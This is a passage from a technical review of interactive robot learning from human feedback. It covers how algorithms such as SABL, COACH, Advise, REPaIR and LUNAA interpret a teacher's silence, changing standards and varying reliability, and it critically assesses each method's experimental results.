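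SABL's success rate on the same task fell from 53% in the first study to 23% in the second. Loftin and colleagues attribute its slower learning to the teachers, nearly all of whom now had experience training dogs. In 59 of the 83 sessions, the teacher was reward-focused in both halves, so SABL received less feedback it could use. Such teachers are also ideal for I-SABL, whose advantage would probably be smaller with the mostly balanced teachers on Mechanical Turk. The second study didn't include the numerical learners, so it is unclear how they would have compared with I-SABL.

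### Tests with simulated teachers

Loftin and colleagues also tested what happens when a robot assumes the wrong strategy. A simulated teacher guided a learner through a grid of 225 cells, and the learner had to work out which of 192 possible policies the teacher had in mind. The table shows the average number of steps this took.

| Simulated teacher | I-SABL | SABL assuming balanced | SABL assuming reward-focused | SABL assuming punishment-focused |
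|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
| Reward-focused | 69 | 153 | 65 | usually failed |
| Punishment-focused | 76 | 191 | usually failed | 51 |

Ignoring silence made learning more than twice as slow with the one-sided teachers, but misreading it usually prevented learning. I-SABL was never far behind SABL with the correct strategy, except perhaps with the punishment-focused teacher, where the estimates were too imprecise to tell. I-SABL received only about 15 rewards and punishments on average from that teacher before it found the policy, compared with 54 from the reward-focused one. As the learner improved, it made fewer mistakes to punish, and it could treat the more frequent silence as approval.

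These are close to ideal conditions. The simulated teachers followed the model exactly, and I-SABL chose among only three strategies, one of which was always correct. It was also given the correct error rate, which affects how much silence can reveal. If the error rate were 0.2 instead of 0.05, silence from the reward-focused teacher would count less than three to one against an action. Among real teachers, Loftin and colleagues measured average error rates of 8.5% in the volunteer studies and 3.4% in one of the Mechanical Turk studies.

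### When habits change

Both algorithms assume that a teacher's silence rates stay the same. This was roughly true in the first volunteer study, where teachers used the same strategy in both halves of 85% of sessions. But the sessions were short, and some people described changing gradually. One ignored mistakes throughout, but rewarded every right response at first and only some once the dog had improved. MacGlashan and colleagues consider this a sensible way to teach, because it saves the teacher effort and needs no separate signal that training is over.

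A robot with fixed settings could badly misinterpret the change. Suppose the reward-focused teacher has praised the red box five times and then stops because the arm seems to have learned. With the settings in the example, nine silences would make the arm switch from the red box to an option it had never tried. I-SABL can revise its estimates, but it gives old and new feedback equal weight, so it may react slowly.

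In the study by Peng and colleagues, 26 of the 30 teachers changed strategy at least once, within a task or between tasks. In 90% of the cases where people went from punishing mistakes to hardly responding at all, the dog had already carried out the command successfully. Their silence probably meant they were satisfied and now just watching.

### Larger tasks

In the rat task, SABL needs only 48 probabilities, one for each of four actions in 12 situations, but it can't apply what it learns about one rat position to the others. The grid test avoided this problem by assuming that the teacher had one of 192 known policies in mind. A robot with many more possible situations can't as easily learn about each one separately or list the policies its teacher might have in mind.

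Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Learning of Environment Dynamics for Sequential Tasks*, adapted the model to tasks with many steps by dropping the strict division into right and wrong actions. The chance of a reward now rises gradually with δ, which measures how much better the action is than the average of all available actions:

P(reward) = (1 − μ⁺) × [(1 − 2ε) × σ(kδ) + ε]

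Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and k sets how sharply the teacher distinguishes between actions. The formula for punishment uses μ⁻ and −δ, and silence takes the remaining probability. With the reward-focused settings, an average action (δ = 0) brings a reward 45% of the time, a punishment 5% and silence 50%. In this version, designers have to set the silence rates by hand, so it doesn't adapt to the individual teacher as I-SABL does.

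### One meaning for everyone

A simpler approach is to give silence the same meaning for every teacher. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) had 26 people judge recorded Pac-Man moves, and on average people were silent 30% of the time. A learner that used their judgements did better when it treated silence as "good", even when the researchers had told people that the learner would take silence to mean the move could have been better.

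But this doesn't show that people usually mean approval when they say nothing. The experimenters had played the recorded games themselves, so most moves were better than random, and labelling every move "good" worked better than labelling every move "bad". Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest tailoring the meaning of silence to each teacher. If a robot mostly fails, treating silence as approval could reinforce its mistakes.

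### A silent teacher or an absent one

SABL also cannot represent a teacher who isn't watching. If the reward-focused teacher looks away for a minute, the dog takes 30 actions without feedback, and SABL counts each silence as evidence that the dog did something wrong.

Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2018), in *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration*, made a robot behave differently when nobody was watching. While the teacher watched, it often tried actions the teacher hadn't seen yet. At other times, it kept to actions that had received more praise than criticism, if there were any. They tested this in a simulated task of pushing a cup to the edge of a table without knocking it off. Total reward was 44% higher than with the standard method when the teacher watched 20 of the 100 rounds, and 6% higher when the teacher watched all of them. With a real robot and ten people,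 the difference was not statistically significant.

The researchers told the robot when someone was watching, so it didn't have to detect this itself. Their method also learned nothing from silence, but SABL could use the same information to identify which silences to ignore.

A robot could also ask for a judgement instead of interpreting silence. In the virtual workshop of Coroiu and colleagues, regular prompts didn't clearly add to people's mental effort, but the prompted judgements were less informative than the ones people gave without being asked.

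## What if the teacher's standard moves as the robot improves?

A teacher may stop praising a drop once the arm has mastered it, and may later object to drops they once praised. Tiredness could explain why the praise stops, but is unlikely to explain the objections. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore tested whether people would reward an action in one setting and punish the same action in another.

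### One step after three histories

The researchers asked workers on Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as quickly as possible without crossing any green ones. After each step, the workers moved a slider from −50 to 50, with "do nothing" at 0 and labels such as scolding and treats on either side.

The instructions described the dog as already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and gave an example. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them by an unnecessarily long route, and a good dog took the shortest safe route. The dog then made three walks, which were scripted and did not depend on the feedback. The first two walks matched the description, and the third was always alright. The researchers compared people's responses to the first step of the third walk, which was the same for everyone.

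| First two walks | Mean response | Median response |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen a bad dog responded significantly more favourably than either of the other groups (p < 0.01 for both), which did not differ significantly from each other. Each group's responses also differed significantly from 0, although the tests for the bad and good dogs were one-sided (p < 0.05). A robot that treated feedback as a fixed label would learn from the bad-dog group that the step was right and from the other two that it was wrong.

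The first group was divided, however. Half of its members gave at least 24, so the rest must have averaged below 0 for the mean to be only 9.8. MacGlashan and colleagues don't report how many people took part. The script may also have exaggerated the difference, because someone who had already punished the alright dog's detour twice without any effect had a reason to punish it harder the third time.

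People also compare a robot with both its own past and the task when they can answer freely. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) showed 34 people recordings of two robots early, midway and late in training, and asked each time how they would help. In some of the 204 answers, people compared the robot with its own past, noting for example that its aim had improved a lot, and in others they compared it with the task, noting for example that it failed even to touch the box. Some people said they would deliberately leave the robot alone, either to let it explore or because it had mastered the task. Participants only said what they would do and did not teach a robot. One researcher did the main sorting of the answers.

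### A standard that follows the robot

The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), changes as the robot learns, because V(s) is the average of the action values in a state, weighted by how often the robot chooses each action.

Suppose the cube arm is holding the red cube, and that the blue box has a value of 2, the table 6 and the red box 10. A teacher whose feedback equals the advantage would respond as follows:

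| What the arm usually does | V | Blue box | Table | Red box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always blue box | 2 | 0 | +4 | +8 |
| Blue and red box equally often | 6 | −4 | 0 | +4 |
| Nearly always red box | 10 | −8 | −4 | 0 |

The table brings the arm a reward at first and a punishment later, although the table's value never changes. The teacher also praises the arm less for the red box as it learns to use the box, and eventually stops. Animal trainers learn to do both on purpose, according to MacGlashan and colleagues. Rewarding a partly correct action shows the animal which direction to take.

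The formula only partly fits the dog experiment. The detour has an advantage of 0 for an alright dog that always takes it, yet people punished the dog for it. The formula also predicts that people will punish a good dog that lapses into the detour more than an alright dog that has never done better, but they did not. Finally, it predicts no praise for a perfect dog, but people in the longer experiment by Ho and colleagues kept giving some. People therefore seem to combine a moving standard with a fixed one, in proportions that probably differ from person to person.

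### From feedback to a new policy

MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) for teachers whose standard changes as the robot improves. An ordinary actor-critic algorithm has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much better or worse than usual each action turned out. In COACH, the teacher takes the place of the critic.

The update rule comes from a standard theorem about improving a policy in small steps. Let π(s, a) be the probability that the robot takes action a in state s, and let θ stand for the adjustable numbers that determine these probabilities. The symbol ∇ means the direction in which to change θ so that a quantity rises fastest. For the robot's expected total reward, ρ, that direction is

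∇ρ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(s, a) · Q(s, a)

where d(s) measures how often the robot visits state s, with later visits counting for less. Three steps lead from here to COACH:

1. Multiply and divide each term by π(s, a). The inner sum becomes an average of Q · ∇π/π over the actions the robot actually takes, so the robot can estimate it one action at a time.
2. Subtract V(s) from Q(s, a). The probabilities in a state always add up to 1, so if some rise, others fall by the same total, and an amount that is equal for all actions cancels out. What remains is the advantage.
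3. Replace the advantage with the teacher's feedback, f.

The result is

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Suppose the arm keeps a score for each of its three options, starting at 0, and chooses with probabilities proportional to exp(score). The rule raises the chosen option's score by αf(1 − π) and lowers each of the others by αf times that option's probability. With α = 0.1, a reward of +4 for the table raises its score by 0.27 and lowers the other two by 0.13. The probability of choosing the table rises from 33% to 43%.

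If f is 0, nothing changes, so a teacher can stop praising a drop that the arm has mastered without making it unlearn the drop. The second step of the derivation also helps explain the effect of a generous teacher. Suppose the arm has only two boxes and picks each half the time. The generous teacher's 9 for a right drop raises the right box's score by 4.5α, and the 6 for a wrong drop lowers it by 3α, so the average gain per drop is 0.75α. The strict teacher's 4 raises it by 2α and the 1 lowers it by 0.5α, which gives the same average. However, each wrong drop also raises the wrong box's score, by 3α with the generous teacher and 0.5α with the strict one, so an unlucky start can mislead the arm much further with the generous teacher.

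### Crediting earlier actions

The rule so far changes the policy for only one action per reward. To let a reward also reach earlier actions, COACH keeps an *eligibility trace*, e, which is a fading record of the directions that would have made recent actions more likely:

e ← λ · e + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

θ ← θ + α · f · e

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, determines how fast the record fades. MacGlashan and colleagues set λ to 0.95 for ordinary rewards and punishments on the TurtleBot. The robot acted every 33 milliseconds, so an action's share of the credit halved in about 0.45 seconds. A separate button gave a reward of +4 with λ at 0.9999, which made the share halve in almost four minutes. The teacher could therefore reward either what the robot had just done or everything it had done for some time.

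### What the proof asks of the teacher

MacGlashan and colleagues prove that COACH reaches a *local optimum*, a policy that no small change can improve. The proof allows the teacher to make random errors, but the feedback for each action a in state s must on average equal Q(s, a) minus an amount that is the same for every action in that state. To do this exactly, a teacher would have to know the robot's probability of choosing each action, which in practice people have to estimate by watching.

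Teachers who give other kinds of feedback can lead COACH to a poor policy. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) point out in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that the published algorithm gives early and late feedback equal weight, as if the discount factor γ were 1. Suppose one route gives rewards of 4 and then 10, while another gives 10 and then 0. The first is better only if γ is above 0.6, but in their analysis COACH prefers it whatever the task's γ.

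Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies each update by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the round began. They prove that it converges whether the teacher gives plain rewards, right-or-wrong feedback or advantages, as long as the teacher is consistent. In the proof for right-or-wrong feedback, the robot keeps earning a point for every right action forever, so the proof doesn't rule out loops in tasks that end at the goal.

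The update can also get stuck. If the arm already chooses the blue box with a probability of 0.999, the factor 1 − π is 0.001, and a punishment hardly lowers the score. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, saw a similar problem when they used COACH in the video game Minecraft. The player sometimes repeated one action, and no amount of feedback could change it. They suspected the cause was the step from a large image to a choice between a few actions.

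Deep COACH, the version of COACH for neural networks, adds a bonus for keeping the action probabilities nearly equal and always takes the most probable action, so a few rewards are enough to change what the player visibly does. Two of the researchers taught the player to walk to a gold block and to patrol a room, in 10 to 15 minutes each and with fewer than 100 rewards and punishments. They gave less feedback as the player improved and almost none by the end. In the first task most of their feedback was negative, unlike that of most untrained teachers in other studies.

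### COACH on a robot and in simulation

On the TurtleBot, COACH learned five behaviours, each in less than two minutes, including the time for checking that it worked:

- going to a ball when it was far away and backing off when it was near
- backing away from a near ball and turning away from a far one
- following the ball
- going back and forth between the ball and a cylinder
- going to the cylinder

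For the last of these, the teacher used the ball, which the robot had already learned to follow, to lure it to the cylinder, and then pressed the +4 button. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER learned only the first three behaviours. It forgot part of the fourth while learning the rest, and its credit window was too short for a reward to cover the whole approach to the cylinder.

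The only teacher was one of the researchers, who deliberately reduced praise over time and varied its size, which is the kind of feedback COACH is designed for. The study shows that an expert can teach a robot quickly this way, but it gives no evidence on whether other people could.

A simulation in the published paper comes closer to testing different teachers. MacGlashan and colleagues had three learners cross a small grid alongside a row of cells they had to avoid. They tested each learner with three kinds of artificial feedback and repeated every combination 99 times. One learner used Q-learning, the rule that the cube arm used for task rewards.

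| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Poor without a trace, reasonable with λ = 0.9 |
| Praise for each right action | Poor, because of loops | Slightly better than COACH | Good |
| Advantage | Mostly poor, and in 14% of runs still poor after 100 rounds | Very poor at first, and no improvement at all in 29% of runs | Best |

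Each learner did best with the type of feedback it assumes, and only COACH, when it had a trace, worked with all three types. The experiment favoured COACH in two ways. The simulation calculated advantages from the learner's exact probabilities, which no person could know. The TAMER rule, as printed, also adds each reward to a running total instead of moving a prediction towards it, so the results may not hold for TAMER in its usual form.

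### Comparing only recent rewards

COACH assumes that the teacher's standard rises because the robot gets better. A standard can also move because the teacher is tired, has learned more about the task or has changed their mind, and no formula predicts these changes. In the example of the three drops, the rewards change from row to row, but the red box always gets more than the table, and the table more than the blue box. A robot could therefore rely instead on comparisons between rewards that the teacher gave at about the same time.

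*Pref-GUIDE* compares ratings that 50 people gave game-playing programs in the GUIDE study. Its researchers suspected that teachers first reward a player for exploring and later expect it to head for the goal. They picked out moments from the same session that looked nearly identical but were far apart in time, and found very different ratings. The ratings were inconsistent, but the cause could be random variation rather than a moving standard.

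The version called Pref-GUIDE Individual trains a separate reward model for each teacher:

1. It takes a window of 10 consecutive ratings, which cover five seconds, and forms all 45 possible pairs.
2. In each pair, it marks the moment with the higher rating as the better one. If the ratings differ by less than 5% of the whole range, it marks the pair as a tie.
3. It moves the window along and repeats this for the rest of the session.
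4. It trains the reward model to predict these comparisons.

Suppose the scale runs from −1 to 1, so that ratings less than 0.1 apart are ties. A player looking for treasure walks in a promising direction and gets five ratings between 0.50 and 0.55. It then bumps into a wall and gets three between 0.20 and 0.25, and finally spots the treasure and gets 0.70 and 0.72. The 45 pairs in this window include 14 ties (10 among the first five ratings, 3 among the next three and 1 between the last two) and 31 pairs with a clear winner. If the teacher had become stricter and rated every moment 0.3 lower, all 45 labels would be the same.

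The reward model predicts a reward for each moment and turns the difference between two rewards into a probability, using the same formula that LfDI uses for costs. If it predicts 1.0 for spotting the treasure and 0.4 for bumping into the wall, the probability that the first is better is 65%. Training widens the gap because the first was better according to the teacher's ratings. For a tie, the penalty is lowest when the two predictions are equal.

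The teachers guided the players for 5 or 10 minutes, depending on the game, and the reward models then took over for another 15 or 50 minutes. The baseline was a reward model that predicted the ratings themselves, while Pref-GUIDE Individual compared ratings over short periods. With the 15 teachers who had scored highest on cognitive tests, Pref-GUIDE Individual beat the baseline in all three games. With all 50 teachers, it fell slightly below the baseline in one game, a search for treasure. Such comparisons can't repair ratings that were poor to begin with.

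The best evidence that timing matters comes from another test with the same 15 teachers. When the researchers formed pairs from the whole session instead of five-second windows, the players did worse. They also did worse without the rule for ties, which suggests that small differences between ratings are mostly noise.

With short windows, though, the model is rarely trained on a direct comparison between very good and very bad play, because a player does much the same thing for five seconds at a time. The order is also reliable only for actions in similar situations. A teacher with a moving standard may give nothing for a perfect routine drop and, seconds later, praise a small improvement in something the arm does badly. Pref-GUIDE would rank the second action higher. The window length and tie margin were the same for everyone, and the researchers suggest fitting both to the individual during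 a warm-up period.

### Forgetting old feedback

Another option is to give older feedback less weight. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) describes a method that learns how strongly to favour recent answers, though the tests used simulated users. A robot that discounts old feedback more heavily follows a new standard faster but has fewer rewards to average out mistakes.

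*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) includes a proof of how much a learner can lose by not reacting when the teacher's preference changes. Suppose the teacher's preference switches from one box to another at a random point in 200 drops. If the arm ignores all feedback, even the best fixed plan makes about 50 mistakes on average. If it changes boxes as soon as the teacher objects, it makes one. But the proof assumes that the feedback clearly shows which action was right. The children in the classroom study misjudged about a quarter of the answers in the grammar game, so a robot that changed its behaviour after every objection from them would rarely settle on one behaviour.

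### What the teacher expects of the robot

If people judge a robot against its usual performance, they should be stricter with a good robot than with a bad one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, expected instead that people would trust a competent robot and leave it alone for longer.

In one experiment, 60 people each watched a robot arm make 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into matching holes, and could push it onto a different path. Without a push, the arm would have succeeded in 75% of attempts for half the people and 25% for the other half.

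| | Weaker robot | Better robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |

Both differences were statistically significant, and they remained when the researchers left out up to half of the attempts to allow for people getting used to the robot. People also stepped in earlier with the better robot, except when its movements disguised where it was going. On direct paths, the better robot had an average of 14% of the way left when people stepped in, compared with 5% for the weaker one. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a good robot to high expectations and give a bad one the benefit of the doubt. This matches the example of the three drops, where a teacher with a moving standard gives the blue box 0 when the arm always chooses it and −8 when the arm has learned better.

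The rates in the table, combined with how often each robot was on course to fail, imply that about a quarter of the weaker robot's uncorrected attempts were failures, compared with about 1% of the better robot's. The teacher's silence would then be a much less reliable sign of approval for a robot that often fails. Wang and colleagues conclude the opposite from a separate measure, which gives 4.1% for the weaker robot and 7.1% for the better one, but those figures are hard to reconcile with their other rates.

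Participants believed that the arm was learning from them, but its skill never changed, so the experiment compared people's standards for two different robots rather than following one person's standard as a robot improved. It also measured physical corrections, which take more effort than pressing a button and may make people more tolerant.

What people expect depends on the learning they can see. Dallas and colleagues classified robots by how often they update what they have learned: never, once after the session, at intervals during it, or continuously. They then reviewed 20 earlier papers, comparing how often each robot updated with what its teachers could observe. In some of those studies the robot didn't learn at all, but its scripted movements or gaze made it look responsive, and people adapted their teaching as if it were making progress.

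A teacher may also keep repeating the same objections because the robot shows no progress, as when it collects feedback all day and updates its policy overnight. Deep COACH can also hide progress, because the arm always takes the most probable action. If feedback has raised the probability of the red box from 10% to 40% but the blue box is still at 45%, the arm still chooses the blue box every time, and the teacher judges it as if it had learned nothing. COACH's proof requires feedback relative to the actual probabilities, so this kind of mismatch can undermine the proof even if the teacher judges the visible behavior perfectly. Dallas and colleagues did not run their own experiment to measure how much such mismatches slow learning.

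## How can a robot judge how far to trust a teacher?

Even if a robot allowed for a teacher's scale, delays, silences and changing standard, it could still learn the wrong thing, because some of the teacher's judgements are mistakes. The children in the classroom study, for example, made more mistakes in the grammar game than in the vocabulary game, so the robot should give their grammar judgements less weight. To do this, a robot needs a way to find out how accurate the teacher is and a rule for turning that accuracy into weight.

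### Labels that are right with probability C

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, supplied the rule with an algorithm called Advise. It treats each human reward as a label that marks the action as right or wrong, and assumes that the label is correct with probability C. (SABL's error rate does the same job, with C equal to 1 − ε.) If d is the number of approving labels minus the number of disapproving ones, the probability that the action is the best one is

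P(best) = Cᵈ / (Cᵈ + (1 − C)ᵈ)

After two approvals and no objections, d is 2:

| Teacher's accuracy, C | Probability that the action is best |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 94% |
| 0.55 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 6% |

If the robot has the correct C, it can learn as much from a teacher who is wrong four times out of five as from one who is right four times out of five, because it can reverse the first teacher's feedback. Only a teacher who is right half the time (C = 0.5) gives it no information.

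Advise is meant for robots that also receive task reward. The robot estimates each action's value, and how uncertain that estimate is, from task reward alone. It then repeatedly draws a random value for each action from within that uncertainty and counts how often each action has the highest value, which gives a second probability that the action is best. Advise multiplies the two probabilities for each action and rescales the results so they add up to 100%.

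Suppose the cube arm is choosing between a red box and a blue box, and its task rewards so far give the red box a 30% chance of being right. If a teacher with C = 0.8 approves the red box twice, that chance rises to 87%. If the teacher has C = 0.55, it rises only to 39%, so the arm still favours the blue box. If the teacher has C = 0.2, it falls to 3%.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated teacher on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. They compared it with three methods that turn feedback into numerical rewards. In Pac-Man, when the teacher labelled every action but was right only 55% of the time, Advise did about as well as a learner without feedback, and the other three methods did worse. The comparison somewhat favoured Advise, because it was given the correct value of C while the other methods kept the settings that had worked best with a perfect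 teacher.

### The wrong value of C

Nobody can give the robot the exact C for a real person, so Griffith and colleagues also tested Advise with wrong values of C. Their simulated teacher labelled half of the actions and was right 80% of the time. The feedback hardly helped when C was set to 0.55, but when C was set to 1, the learner did better in both games than with the correct value of 0.8.

They warn against relying on this. At C = 1, a single approval of the blue box raises its probability to 100%, overriding everything the arm has learned from task reward until the teacher objects. A teacher who labels half of all actions soon corrects a mistaken approval, but one who rarely responds may not.

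Overestimating C does far more harm when the teacher is usually wrong. If C is set to 0.8 and its true value is 0.2, two approvals count 16 to 1 in favour of an action when they should count 16 to 1 against it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021) fixed C at 0.8 for simulated teachers of various accuracies and found that a wrong value severely damaged learning.

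### Checking the teacher against task reward

Yamagata and colleagues estimate C during learning instead. Suppose a teacher has approved the blue box eight times and objected to it twice. Either the blue box is right and the teacher is 80% accurate, or it is wrong and the teacher is 20% accurate. With only two boxes, the labels fit both explanations equally well, so the method uses task reward to choose between them. It starts with C = 0.5 and repeats two steps:

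1. It calculates P, the probability that the blue box is best, from task reward and the labels, using the current C.
2. It sets C to the expected share of correct labels. An approval is correct with probability P and an objection with probability 1 − P, so here C = [8P + 2(1 − P)] / 10.

This version of the example uses one C for both boxes. If task reward gives the blue box a 70% chance, C rises to 0.62 in the first round and to about 0.8 after further rounds. If task reward gives it a 30% chance, C falls to 0.38 and then to about 0.2. At exactly 50%, C stays at 0.5. A small difference in these chances can therefore determine whether the robot follows the teacher or does the opposite.

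Early in learning, that lean may be wrong. The method therefore averages its estimates over the situations the robot meets, giving more weight to situations with many labels and large action values. The robot can then estimate a teacher's accuracy where it already knows the task well, and use that estimate where it has learned little.

A test of this in Pac-Man used eight simulated teachers, whose accuracies ranged from 0.2 to 0.9 and who each responded to a fifth of the actions. The estimates of all eight accuracies converged to the right values. With one teacher at a time, a teacher with an accuracy of 0.2 was about as useful as one with an accuracy of 0.8.

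*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) replaced the single estimate of C with a range of values and their probabilities, so that a few labels don't make the estimate look more certain than it is. The learner worked with teachers whose true accuracies were 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. It still performed best when the teacher was 80% accurate and the researchers gave it that figure, so having to estimate C made it perform worse. All the teachers were simulated.

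*TIRL* (Rutard, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2020) describes a learner with an actor-critic, a model of the teacher and a separate trust model. The learner uses task reward and occasional teaching signals, and the trust model improved its results with different simulated teachers in a maze.

### Trust that depends on the situation

A single C can't describe a teacher who is reliable about some things and mistaken about others. Someone who doesn't know how far a robot arm can bend, for example, may give good feedback except near the limits of its joints. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, therefore estimate trust separately for each action in each situation. Their method, REPaIR, records the highest total task reward of any round that included the action, and compares it with the same figure for other actions:

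trust in an approval = (this action's best total − lowest best total) / (highest best total − lowest best total)

Trust in an objection is 1 minus the trust in an approval of the same move. Suppose the best totals range from −20 to 100, and the best round in which the arm put the red cube in the blue box earned 80. An approval of that move has a trust of 0.83, and an objection has a trust of 0.17. In a simulated sorting task with Advise as the learner, REPaIR kept feedback with a trust of at least 0.35, reversed it at 0.05 or below, and discarded anything in between. With these thresholds, it would keep the approval and discard the objection.

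The researchers varied the share of situations in which a simulated teacher was right. When the teacher was right in 40% of them, Advise with REPaIR did better than Advise alone at all ten values of C. When the teacher was always right, it did better than Advise alone at six of the values and worse at three. The two thresholds needed tuning for each task and learning algorithm, but not for each teacher.

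REPaIR was also tested on a real robot arm learning to grasp a cup. The "teacher" was a camera system that could not detect the cup when the arm blocked its view. REPaIR had the highest average score, but with five runs per method the differences were not statistically significant.

### Evidence within the feedback

Other methods need no task reward. He, Chen and An (2020), in *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, start from the observation that people often can't tell the best action from one that is nearly as good. Advise and SABL both treat approval of a second-best action as an error. He and colleagues treat it as normal, and assume that approval becomes rarer with distance from the teacher's favourite action:

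P(approval) = μ⁺ × exp(−distance² / 2σ²)

μ⁺ is the chance that the teacher approves the favourite action, and σ measures the teacher's tolerance for other actions. If μ⁺ is 0.9 and σ is 1, the teacher approves the favourite 90% of the time, an action one step away 55% of the time and an action two steps away 12% of the time. If σ is 2, the last two figures rise to 79% and 55%.

The algorithm, ABLUF, alternates between guessing the teacher's favourite actions and estimating σ, much as I-SABL alternates between estimating the right actions and the silence rates. If a teacher approves the neighbours of an apparent favourite almost as often as the favourite itself, ABLUF's estimate of σ rises. This requires actions that have an order, such as brightness levels, so it doesn't suit the cube arm's boxes, which have none.

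Li, Das and Taylor (2024), in *CANDERE-COACH*, look for individual labels that don't fit. They first train a classifier, a small neural network, on a few labels known to be correct, so that it predicts whether the teacher should approve an action. The robot then learns from batches of new labels:

1. The classifier calculates how surprising each label is. An approval to which it gave a 90% chance is unsurprising, and an objection to the same action is very surprising.
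2. If 30% of the teacher's labels are wrong, the method keeps the 70% that are least surprising.
3. It reverses some of the most surprising labels, on the grounds that the opposite of a wrong yes-or-no label is right.
4. Deep COACH learns from the kept and reversed labels, and so does the classifier.

In a simulated pole-balancing task, plain Deep COACH eventually learned even with 40% of the labels wrong, provided feedback was unlimited. When the number of labels was limited, its performance dropped sharply. The filtered version learned from limited feedback with 30% of labels wrong in all three of Li and colleagues' tasks. With 40% wrong, it still outperformed the alternatives, but it was unstable in pole balancing and fell short of success in landing a spacecraft.

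The filter depends on unusually good information. It needs the share of wrong labels in advance, and in pole balancing it also needed roughly 25 to 40 correct labels to start with. When 30% of those starting labels were wrong, it performed worse. The scripted teacher made mistakes at random, but a person with a misconception makes the same mistake every time, and a classifier trained on that mistake would give the wrong label a high probability.

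### Results with people

He and colleagues tested ABLUF with 40 people who trained a virtual dog to catch rats. With ABLUF, the dog caught more rats per step than with I-SABL and ended closer to the best policy. In a second experiment, 40 students taught a lamp which of ten brightness levels they preferred for reading, watching videos and talking. The baseline was UCB, a standard method for choosing among options, which counted approval as +1, objection as −1 and silence as 0. Participants also set the brightness themselves, for comparison.

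| Method | Average steps per situation |
|---|---|
| ABLUF | 6.0 |
| Setting the brightness directly | 7.9 |
| I-SABL | 8.2 |
| UCB | 14.7 |

ABLUF's advantage was statistically significant. People who set the lamp themselves often overshot, going from much too bright to much too dark. Both experiments had many nearly right actions, the situation I-SABL's assumptions fit worst. The researchers compared learned and fixed values of σ only in simulation, so the human results support the idea of tolerance more than the idea of fitting it to each person.

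Scherf, Turan and Koert (2022) studied real misconceptions in *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*. Twenty-eight people told a robot which action to take next, which is advice and not reward, but the problem of trust is the same. The robot had to sort objects by weight, which only its own sensors could measure. The objects were blue or orange and the boxes had labels in the same colours, so many people assumed they should sort by colour. They gave good advice about approaching and grasping objects, but often told the robot to put objects in the wrong box.

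The method, LUNAA, calculates three kinds of trust for each piece of advice and uses the lowest:

- **Consistency** depends on how often the person has given the same advice in that situation. If 8 of the last 10 suggestions agree, it is 0.6, and if half or fewer agree, it is 0.
- **Retrospective optimality** is REPaIR's comparison of total task rewards.
- **Behavioural cues** are slow responses and facial movements that may show uncertainty.

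Scherf and colleagues trained a simulated learner on the recorded advice. With the first two kinds of trust, it learned significantly faster than a learner whose trust in people fell at the same rate in every situation. It also learned faster than one that used no advice.

Response times were useful only when people had reason to doubt themselves. In a later task, people took a median of 2.6 seconds to choose a box for an unfamiliar object and 1.2 seconds for a familiar one. But when they sorted by colour without being told the results, they chose boxes slightly faster than they gave other advice (1.6 seconds against 1.8), even though they often chose the wrong one. Facial movements didn't clearly separate certain from uncertain advice, and the researchers left out seven bearded participants because the software couldn't read their faces well.

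### Feedback from brain signals

Some feedback is read from the teacher's brain activity, which adds a second source of error. When people see a robot make a mistake, their brains produce a characteristic signal called an error-related potential, which electrodes on the scalp can pick up. A program called a decoder uses the recording to estimate how likely it is that the person noticed an error. The teacher doesn't have to press anything, but decoders work better for some people than for others.

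Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used recordings from 12 people to train a simulated arm to move an object past obstacles. The arm's reward was the task reward plus a weighted estimate that nothing was wrong, which a decoder made from the recordings. The decoder's accuracy was mostly between 70% and 90%, but it was barely above chance for some people. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts on average, compared with none using the task reward alone and 54% using a detailed reward designed by hand. The arm improved even with the weaker decoders.

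Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, varied the weight on a similar task with the same recordings:

| Weight of the brain signal | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 (task reward only) | 22% |
| 0.1 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 37% |
| 0.4 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 14% |

With a weight of 0.3, learning sped up for nearly all 12 people. With 0.5, the arm did worse than it did without the signal, and the researchers suspect that decoding errors made it too cautious. Results varied widely between runs, so the small differences in the table mean little. The best weight also differed between experiments. Kim, Shin and Lee got their best results with 0.7, the highest they tried. The two studies trained the arm for different lengths of time and converted the decoder's output into reward differently.

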